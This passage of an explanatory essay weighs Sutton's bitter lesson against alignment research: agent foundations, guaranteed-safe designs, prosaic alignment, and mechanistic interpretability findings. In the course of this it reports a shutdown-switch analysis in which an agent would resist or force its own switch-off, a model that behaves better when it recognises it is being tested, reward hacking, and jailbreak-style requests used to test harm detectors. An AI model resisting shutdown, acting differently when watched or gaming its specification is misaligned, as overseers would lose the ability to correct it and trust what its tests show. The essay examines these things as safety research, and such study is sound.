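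A designer can expect structure to last if the assumption behind it is exactly true over the whole range of use, which is easy to misjudge. In Brehmer's study, rotating a scene of falling objects preserves the physics only if the direction of gravity rotates too. Forgetting this would have built in a false symmetry, leaving the network unable to distinguish "down" from "sideways" at any scale. AlphaFold 2's frames were accurate for amino acids and became a handicap only when the designers wanted to include other molecules.

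The structure must also run efficiently on available hardware and leave the network trainable. Convolution met both conditions, which may be why it performed about as well as vision transformers on billions of images. Many equivariant networks don't meet them yet. Engineering can change this, so a structured method that trails general methods today may overtake them later without any change in its theory.

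Building in a false assumption can still be the right choice for someone who will never reach the point where a general method overtakes. A company that has to ship a product in three years, or a laboratory with a few hundred measurements of a rare disease, will not get that far. In AlphaFold 3's tests on ten RNA structures, the best entry that relied on human experts still did better than the network. Brooks's advice to count the whole cost of a solution applies most clearly in these cases, while Sutton's argument applies to the field as a whole, whose compute keeps growing.

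Some tasks also require a property to hold every time. A network that has learned a symmetry to a similarity of 0.99 may be as accurate on average as one with the symmetry built in, but a chemist who needs the left-handed version of a drug can't use the right-handed one. More training makes such errors rarer, but a built-in rule prevents them entirely if it is correct and properly implemented.

The hardest condition to meet is knowing in advance that an assumption is true. Good results at small scale don't establish this. In the invented example, the false assumption gives an error of 0.30 at *C* = 1, slightly less than the 0.31 from the true one. Physicists had confirmed that the laws of motion don't depend on direction long before anyone trained a neural network. The designers of grammars and hand-written chess evaluations had no such independent evidence and knew only that their systems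 worked well on the computers of the time.

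## What the record implies for alignment theory that assumes a structured agent

Some alignment researchers begin with a mathematical description of an agent that has beliefs, a goal and a procedure for choosing actions. Developers don't build those parts into large language models. In light of the bitter lesson, the description can look like another neat idea that scaled-up learning will supersede, as it did grammars and generalized cylinders. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what researchers use the description for.

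### The expected-utility agent

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did much of this work in the 2010s. Researchers in the field expect agency to be the same whatever the agent is made of, just as addition is the same on an abacus and a computer. The post *Agent foundations* concedes that they are still working out which mathematical objects describe agency.

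The usual starting point is an agent that gives every possible outcome *o* a utility *U*(*o*), a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two roads. The motorway gets the parcel there early nine times in ten (worth 10) and otherwise leaves it stuck in traffic (worth 0). The back road always gets it there an hour later (worth 8). The motorway's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot takes it. The expected-utility formula has elegance of content because it divides the agent neatly into what it believes, *P*, and what it wants, *U*.

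John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the main argument for this formula in the 1940s. They proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. One condition is that preferences don't run in a circle. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and lose three pence every time it returns to where it started.

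The theorem concerns an agent's choices, not its inner workings. An agent can satisfy it without storing a list of utilities anywhere.

MIRI's researchers thought the formula left out something important because it treats the agent as separate from its world and able to work out every consequence of an action. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and its model of that world has to fit inside the agent. It may also alter itself or meet copies of itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI named these problems "embedded agency" in 2018. Sutton's big world hypothesis also starts from the premise that the world is larger than the agent.

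### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result deals with one of these problems, uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows. In standard probability theory, a perfect reasoner gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so it would know the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π because the definition of π determines it. A computer that can't calculate that digit should presumably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%, but the standard theory doesn't allow this.

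In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a test for reasonable beliefs of this kind. They treated each belief as the market price of a contract that pays $1 if a statement proves true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a belief of 30%. The beliefs pass the test if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

For example, suppose the market prices "this digit of π is 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader sells contracts on 1,000 digits, a few at a time, and collects $300. About a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7, so the trader pays out about $100 and keeps $200. The trader could repeat this forever, so the market fails the test unless the price falls towards 10 cents.

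Garrabrant's group also gave an algorithm that passes, though it is far too slow to use on any interesting problem. Each day it adds more strategies from a list of all the fast trading strategies, gives each a limited budget, and sets prices at which their combined trades cannot keep making money. The group proved that these prices approach a consistent set of probabilities, and that they reflect patterns like the one in the digits long before the algorithm can calculate the digits themselves.

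Logical induction has elegance of method and mathematical tractability but almost no elegance of content. Nobody tells the algorithm that the digits of π look random. Cyc, a project begun in 1984, tried to write down common sense as logical statements, and its builders supplied the contents, as the designers of grammars did. Critics have compared MIRI's papers to Cyc, but this difference makes the comparison a poor one for logical induction. Logical induction's weakness is its running time, which grows so fast that cheaper chips would hardly help.

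### Guaranteed-safe designs

A later proposal puts the structure around an AI system instead of inside it. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others described a family of designs under the title "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". Each design has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
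- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A simple example is a reservoir with a capacity of 1,000 units. In the world model, at most 50 units flow in each hour, and the outlet valve can release 60 an hour. The specification is that the reservoir never overflows. An AI system controls the valve freely unless the level is above 900 at the hourly check, in which case a fixed rule opens the valve fully. The level can therefore rise to at most 900 + 50 = 950 before the rule lowers it. This proof holds for any AI system, including a network that nobody understands.

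If a storm brings in 200 units an hour, the level can go from 900 to 1,100 between checks, and the reservoir overflows even though the proof is still correct. More generally, suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most *ε* according to the model, and the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most *δ*. The true chance of harm is then at most *ε* + *δ*. If the model could be off by one in a hundred, a proof that the chance of harm is at most one in a million guarantees only that the true chance is at most just over one in a hundred.

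The bitter lesson applies directly to the world model because Sutton doubts that people can describe the outside world simply. Engineers can describe a reservoir well enough, but a general assistant that writes software, gives medical advice and negotiates contracts would need a model of nearly everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help write the model. That would shift the work to search and learning, as Sutton would want, but people would still have to check that the model matches the world.

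Nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system acting in the open world. In January 2026 Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The new estimate applies even if alignment research makes no further progress, so it does not depend on guaranteed-safe designs arriving in time. It is a judgement about current AI systems and does not test those designs.

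### Blueprint, ideal limit and explanation

A theory of agents can specify how to build one, describe an ideal limit, or explain systems that are already trained.

Steam engines show the difference. Engineers ran them for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 how efficient an engine can be. An engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and gives off waste heat at *T*₂ can turn at most 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of the heat it takes in into work. Between 500 and 300 kelvin, that is 40%. Carnot's ideal engine would be useless as a blueprint, because it would have to run infinitely slowly. But his limit applies to every engine, including those whose builders had never heard of it. It also helps explain real engines, because an engineer who measures 10% efficiency can look for the losses that account for the gap between 10% and 40%.

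MIRI's researchers seem to have had more than one use in mind for their theory. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who now works on agent foundations, believes that MIRI once meant to build an AGI from it (*What just happened?*, 2026). He also recalls that in 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI explained its research by asking which problems would remain unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler".

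A standard example at MIRI was a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to program it, even for an infinitely fast computer, because the machine would learn its own picture of the world and the programmer would have to define "diamond" in terms of that picture before it existed. More compute would help the machine plan, but it wouldn't specify the goal. Sutton's argument depends on compute becoming cheap, so it is a weak objection to research on problems that would remain if compute were free.

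Computer chess is a precedent in favour of studying ideal methods. Claude Shannon pointed out in 1950 that a machine could in principle play perfect chess by following every line to the end of the game. No computer can do this, but later programmers learned from the idea what their shallower searches were approximating. Logical induction has not yet led to a comparable practical method.

### The argument from the record

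The case against agent foundations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable AI comes from general methods and a great deal of compute.
2. Systems built that way lack the architecture that the theory assumes.
3. A theory about other architectures doesn't help to align them.
4. So the theory deserves low priority.

The force of each premise depends on how researchers want to use the theory.

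| Premise | Blueprint | Ideal limit | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled general methods win | Strong objection | Little bearing | Makes an explanation more valuable |
| Trained systems lack the architecture | Strong objection | Weak objection | Serious, but unsettled |
| Other theories don't transfer | Mostly true | False for some results | Assumes what needs showing |

The first premise is well supported, at least for language models. Few people now expect a small group to design a general AI from first principles and overtake companies that spend billions on training. This weakens the case for using the theory as a blueprint, even if a designed system would be safer, because customers and investors would choose the more capable system unless law or shared fear stopped them.

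The second premise is true of language models only in the sense that nobody designs the parts into them. It is false of MuZero, which evaluates positions and plans ahead with a learned model. Training might also produce something similar inside a language model, and whether it does is a question for interpretability research.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that training will produce an explicit search for ways to reach a stored goal. Search takes a lot of computation, and training favours networks that get good results with little, so he expects them to rely mostly on rules of thumb. Critics pointed to OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Shah replied that getting better answers by thinking longer is very different from containing a goal that someone could find and replace.

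Expected utility theory rules out very little if it is only a claim about behaviour, as its defenders can also argue it always was. For example, a machine that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. The theory makes predictions only once someone adds an assumption about the system's goals.

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong offered bacteria as a test. Many bacteria can turn nutrient A into nutrient B and back again. The contributor predicted, without having checked, that a bacterium that uses its resources consistently should shut down one of the reactions, because running both at once burns energy and achieves nothing. Biologists find that cells tend to suppress such loops, but also that some organisms benefit from running them, for instance by generating heat. The prediction therefore works only if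 we know everything the organism gains from the loop. The same problem would arise with a language model, because its goals are what the researcher is trying to find out.

*Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* states the third premise directly, with MIRI's approach as its example. The premise fails for results that don't depend on how an agent came to exist. For example, in 2015 Soares and colleagues studied an agent with an off switch. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from finishing its task and *x* from letting people switch it off. It has a reason to keep people away from the switch if *x* is below 10, and to make them press it if *x* is above 10. It is indifferent only when the two utilities are equal, and the expected utility of finishing changes as the work goes on. An agent that automatically adjusts *x* to match still has no reason to keep the switch working.

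Results about ideal agents apply to a trained network to the extent that the network pursues outcomes consistently. They can identify problems before anyone observes them, such as the possibility that rewarding a system for accepting shutdown may not be enough. Engineers still need experiments to find out how strongly an actual network pursues any outcome, and therefore how large these problems are.

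The conclusion follows fairly well for blueprints. For the other two uses, the record justifies asking for evidence that the theory transfers, but it doesn't justify assuming that it can't.

### Prosaic AGI and the case for iteration

In 2016, Paul Christiano, who had written several agent-foundations papers, proposed focusing instead on "prosaic AGI", his term for general AI that people build by known methods, without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". He thought this case was worth studying early because it was conceivable, nobody would know how to align such a system, and building it would not necessarily teach anyone how.

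According to Ngo, Christiano was arguing against people who thought useful work had to wait until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like, and against others who thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano also expected AI to improve gradually, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had predicted a much more sudden rise. Ngo judges that events have supported Christiano's view. Gradual improvement favours learning from experience, because weaker systems can fail before stronger ones are built.

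Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a more general case for experiment in their 2022 series Pragmatic AI Safety. They argued that researchers had advanced deep learning a great deal by trying things and measuring the results, with little help from mathematical proofs. They inferred that proofs were unlikely to do much for safety either.

A reader objected that this conflates what improves capability with what ensures safety. Theory had guided machine learning for decades, and automated learning displaced it because it produced more capable systems. The reader drew the opposite conclusion, that a theoretical approach to safety may require people to accept less capable systems. Woodside agreed that if trial and error could never ensure safety, its success with capability would be irrelevant and the field should work on theory, however poor the odds, but he did not believe that it never could.

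Their disagreement is therefore about what trial and error can achieve. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, including in how well they follow their developers' written specifications. This supports Woodside's view. But the post also concludes that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes, and that resistance to deliberate attacks remains an unsolved problem.

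A commenter on a 2023 post by Soares cited the Wright brothers as a precedent, arguing that they solved the problem of control by making gliders that flew well, not by setting capability aside until they had a theory. The brothers found that the published data on wings was unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 wing shapes. By the end of 1902 they had made over a thousand glides and could control their aircraft around all three axes. Their method also depended on being able to recover from failures. A glider that came down on the sand at Kitty Hawk could usually fly again, and the brothers added an engine only after they could steer.

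### Soares's three obstacles

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares accepts the bitter lesson and agrees that the fastest route to powerful AI is probably one that reveals little about how that AI works. He does not infer that there is nothing to understand. He thinks that without a science of artificial minds, the chances of aligning AI that is smarter than people are "quite dim".

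His argument assumes less about architecture than one might expect. He assumes that developers want systems that can steer events towards narrow targets, such as a working cancer cure, over long periods, and that such systems will behave as if they care about outcomes. He makes no claim about the internal mechanism behind this behaviour. He also expects a trained system to end up caring about odd correlates of what its training rewarded. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up liking ice cream, specifically when it is frozen.

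The first obstacle, according to Soares, is that most research that helps people direct an AI system also helps them make it more capable. He expects the inside of a network to be a mess of coincidences and workarounds. Anyone who untangles it, he thinks, will see what makes the system inefficient, probably before seeing how to direct it. Practical alignment work gives his claim some support. OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, and Ngo cites the company's finding that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Research that its developers justified partly by safety therefore made the model more useful, but the gain came from engineering rather than the deep understanding that Soares has in mind.

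The second obstacle is that officials could not tell a real solution from a false one. Soares imagines one company saying that its model rarely uses offensive language, another saying that its model can't deceive people yet, and a third promising that its AI systems will inform on each other. He would have more confidence in scientists who could hand-write small programs that do part of what a network does, or who could predict a network's strange failures in advance.

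His third obstacle is that a theory has to work on the first attempt that matters. He compares this to choosing a dictator. If a town lets Bob play dictator on trial, his good conduct is weak evidence about what he would do with an army, because he knows the townspeople can still throw him out. Likewise, an AI system that could take control would have options it never had in testing, and only a theory of how it thinks could connect its behavior in testing to what it would do with those options.

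This last obstacle counts against theory as well as against trial and error. Soares points out that Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries, yet would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in the orbit of Mercury. He would therefore prefer to stop building more powerful AI and look for other routes, such as copying human minds onto computers, rather than rush into agent foundations. Making AI a science again is his second choice, and even that depends on someone preventing the science from leading to disaster first.

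In the comments on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a defender of Soares said that the trouble with trained networks was people's inability to predict or explain them, not their inelegance. This correction is useful because whether a system is acceptable for safety depends on whether engineers can predict it, not on how tidy it is. A critic replied that people who became worried because of confident predictions of hidden, independent goals should worry less if no evidence for such goals appears. The critic has a point about consistency, but a lack of evidence is less reassuring while the tools for finding such goals are poor.

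### Ngo's proposal and the comparison with Newton

Ngo agrees that events have vindicated the idea of prosaic AGI, since developers have come much closer to AGI without, in his judgement, learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he separates Christiano's prediction from the research strategy that came with it. He thinks Christiano and MIRI both valued understanding intelligence mainly as a means of building an aligned AGI from scratch. In his view, they overlooked the possibility that developers could build an AGI without understanding it and then use a theory of intelligence to align it.

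Ngo now works on agent foundations for that purpose. The objection to blueprints does not apply to his proposal, because he accepts the networks that companies are training. But the theory then has to explain those networks, which is harder than describing an ideal agent. Mathematicians can establish facts about ideal agents by proof alone, whereas an explanation of trained networks has to match what they do. *Agent foundations* reports that its author finds it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to the work. If that is typical of the field, researchers will have to work differently to use the theory as Ngo proposes. Commenting on the first post in Ngo's series, one early contributor to agent foundations called the subject great fun but saw little connection between it and the AI systems now being developed.

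Another commenter on that first post thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Any simple theory would rest on absurd idealisations, and studying human intelligence more closely seemed more relevant. Someone replied by asking whether people would have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin and mathematical reasoning before Turing. From the outside, a messy subject looks like one that nobody has understood yet. The person replying admitted that nobody has ever found a simple theory for some fields. According to a further comment, hardly anyone had seriously tried to find one for intelligence, at least compared with the effort spent on deep learning.

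The list of Newton, Darwin and Turing, like Sutton's list of fields, includes only cases where the favoured approach won. A fair sample would also include the linguists who expected a compact grammar to account for ordinary English, and IBM's speech researchers, who were sure that grammar would beat word counts. The lists show that an approach can succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed in a new field.

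The examples also differ in what their theories let people calculate. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to calculate where a planet will be next year, but biologists can't use Darwin's theory, which is about as simple, to calculate an elephant's anatomy. Ngo drew a related distinction in 2018, when he was more sceptical, by asking whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact formula, while fitness is a real and useful idea that nobody can calculate from an animal's body, and applying it to a particular species takes a lot of fieldwork.

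Natural selection is a simple process with complicated results, and so is gradient descent. If a simple theory of trained networks exists, it may describe how training shapes them instead of dividing the finished system into beliefs, goals and a planner. Such a theory would be consistent with the bitter lesson, but it would help safety only if it predicted what a network will do in conditions its developers have not tried. Darwin's theory gives its least detailed guidance on predictions of this kind.

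### Why a record about capability doesn't settle safety

Competition in AI selects for capability, and one group's success is enough to advance it. Suppose 100 research groups each try a method with a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The groups that fail lose time and money, and everyone else copies the winner. Under these conditions, it makes sense to try many methods, keep those that score well and leave the explanation for later.

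Preventing a catastrophe is a different kind of problem, because every system has to avoid causing one. If 100 powerful systems each have a 99% chance of never causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the chance that none of them ever does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Copying the best system afterwards doesn't undo the harm another has already caused.

Testing can reduce this risk, but demonstrating a very low failure rate takes many tests. If a system fails with probability *p* on each task, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So an engineer who wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million tasks needs about three million tests with no failures. The tests must also resemble real use, and Soares's example of Bob shows why they might not.

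The historical record contains almost no evidence about whether hand-structured systems are safer. Nobody scored Deep Blue or AlexNet on how well its builders could vouch for its behaviour under new conditions. If hand-structured systems had been much easier to vouch for, they would still have lost at chess, Go and image recognition, and the record would look the same.

The difficulty of defining concepts by hand does carry over to alignment. "Harm" and "what the user really wants" are at least as hard to define as a cat or a strong Go position, so a safety specification that depends on such a definition will probably contain errors that allow reward hacking. The reservoir specification avoids this problem because "never overflow" means exactly what its designers intend. Proofs are therefore most promising for narrow properties that people can state precisely, such as limits on which machines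 an AI system can reach.

How much priority theory deserves also depends on what early failures will be like. If they are small, visible and correctable, as Christiano's gradual picture suggests, developers can learn about alignment much as they learned about capability. If the first serious failure could be permanent, they need grounds for confidence about conditions they have never tested. A true theory could supply those grounds, as the laws of motion do for a bridge that has not yet carried a load, but a theory that merely seems elegant could make developers just as confident without making their systems safe.

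## Whether trained networks contain structure people can understand

AlexNet's edge detectors show that a network can learn understandable structure that nobody built into it. So the failure of hand-written grammars and generalized cylinders doesn't establish Sutton's second moral, that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex".

Mechanistic interpretability tests the claim by trying to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Researchers can read every number in the network, but the numbers are unlabeled. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quotes his colleague Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Early work on vision networks was encouraging. Researchers found single neurons (the units that make up a network's layers) that responded to wheels or to cars,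 and found that the car neuron used the output of the wheel neurons for the area below the car.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole algorithm that one small network had learned. The network, a one-layer transformer, had to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and quickly memorised those but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes over the same pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

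The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 o'clock is a turn of 300° and five hours is a turn of 150°. Together they make 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, which points at 3. The network does the same with 113 positions. It represents each number by sines and cosines, combines them using the identities taught in school trigonometry, and gives every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score of

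cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct, but with only one value of *k*, a wrong answer can score almost as high. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

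This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda's group replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error fell to about a fifth. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The group could also explain why test accuracy had jumped suddenly. The circular mechanism had been growing for some time, and the jump came when training removed the memorised answers.

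The network learned to use circles without being given them, so training can produce neat structure. But clock arithmetic has an exact mathematical form, as the symmetries of physics do, whereas English may not. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same sum. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of such features in a two-layer network to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting values favour some features over others.

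### The case that large models are too complex

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reverse-engineering will not work for large models. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, whereas a person can keep about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that a person could hold in mind would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If that much compression were possible, they reason, the model could probably have been far smaller in the first place. The adding network fits their reasoning, since it uses more than 200,000 parameters to do what a programmer can write in one line of code.

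An explanation of a trained network may not have to fit in a paragraph. Nobody can hold an encyclopedia in mind, but people can look up the entry they need. The useful questions for safety are often narrow, such as whether a model is trying to deceive the person it is talking to.

Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. A summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. An explanation that correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.99% of requests would still be wrong about 100,000 requests in a billion. The 5% of variation that the formula missed in the adding network was harmless noise, but nobody can assume the same about what an explanation of a language model misses.

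*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) compares large networks to ecosystems, where there may be no quicker way to find out what will happen than to let it happen. It quotes Olah's remark that machine learning has "the elegance of biology, not the elegance of math or physics". A commenter replied that coarse predictions may still be easy to make. We can't say which moves AlphaZero will make without running it, but a rough idea of how it works is enough to predict that it will win. The commenter suggested that researchers might likewise find the part of an AI system that checks whether it is still in a test, and see what happens when they interfere with it, but called this picture unrealistically optimistic.

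When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and used the difference to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the case to argue that researchers can do something useful with a model's internals without understanding the model deeply.

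Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record:

- Pictures of what makes a neuron fire looked convincing for some neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision. Some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences.
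- DeepMind spent months tracing one skill in its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The explanation got worse when the question format changed slightly.

Critics chose this list, but the weakness it describes is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics found brain activity that predicted social emotions. The paper collects evidence that popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation should at least do better on a trained network than on a random one. The formula for clock arithmetic is better supported, because it gives the right answers, which a random network doesn't.

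Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that mechanistic interpretability persists because it attracts researchers with "neat aesthetic tastes", in the sense of AI's old division between neats and scruffies. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, as a meteorologist starts from pressure systems and not from molecules. Their approach depends on there being understandable structure at that level.

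### Sparse autoencoders

Language models were harder to interpret than vision models. Amodei recalls that his colleagues found a few neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority seemed to respond to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Two neurons can hold three concepts, for example, if "boat" is the pair of values (1, 0), "jazz" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron looks meaningless on its own because it reacts to all three. But multiplying the first value by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, then adding the results, gives about 1 for jazz and about −0.5 for boat or tax. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

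A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to recover such concepts without being told what they are. It takes the list of values *x* at some point in the model and rebuilds it as a sum of fixed directions:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Training adjusts the directions *d* to make the copy accurate while penalising the number of nonzero *f*s. Researchers call each *f* a feature and guess its meaning from the texts that activate it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

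SAEs therefore rest on the assumption that a model's activity breaks down into a few readable concepts at a time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether this breakdown was useful for detecting harmful intent in requests to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 new ones, with unfamiliar tricks for getting round the model's refusals. They also added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

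The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values with weights fitted to labelled examples. On the new requests it scored 0.999, where 1 means every harmful request ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

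The DeepMind team had expected a detector made of a few readable concepts to cope better with new tricks, because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. This assumed that human-readable structure is a good inductive bias, but a method that learned whatever worked did better. The sparse autoencoders also lost information, since a probe did worse on their reconstruction of the model's activity than on the original.

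But the probe's success is also some evidence against Sutton's second moral. Harmful intent sounds like a messy concept, yet a single weighted sum identified it almost perfectly. Although people had to supply the labels, and the result doesn't show how the model uses the information, it does show that the information is present in a very simple form.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in an early version of the test, which had all its questions in the harmless group. The team noticed this because one of the best SAE features for telling the two groups apart responded to question marks. Fixing such flaws presumably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

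The team cut back its work on SAEs, partly because other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives could match SAEs even at spotting bad data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe being fooled several times by promising results that disappeared once they looked for a strong baseline, and write that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Their experience clearly illustrates Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about taste, though they did publish the result they hadn't wanted.

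Researchers still use SAEs for exploration, when they don't know in advance what to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for studying worrying behaviour, but reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax.

### Reading the neurons of larger models

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons make sense without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of that early evidence.

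His preliminary figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, on a generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

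In his account, a neuron that seems to respond to a jumble of things often started with one pattern and extended to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a similar example from an Anthropic research programme. A neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 fires for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are connected only by what the neuron contributes to the output, the name "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

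The 90% is a share of neuron poles with a recognisable job, not a share of the model's behaviour. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, comes closer to measuring behaviour. The model tested sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks, or 7.8%, raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. If ten times the compute lowers the error by 11%, as Kaplan's group found, a 2.9% rise is roughly what one would expect from cutting the training compute by almost half. The lost accuracy could include some of the edge cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

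inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed grew about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. Explaining a single token therefore takes more work as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to read.

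*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the research but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs. Goodfire's commercial interest in the answer is another reason for caution. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership and was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

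If Cammarata is broadly right, he and the sceptics are talking about different kinds of complexity. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. Describing each pole in ten words would take 33 million words, or about nine months of full-time reading. The 2–4% that nobody understands would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. A list of parts would still not explain how they work together. So a paragraph can't explain the network, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, but a very long reference work may be able to describe its parts in fairly plain language.

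### Potts's replies

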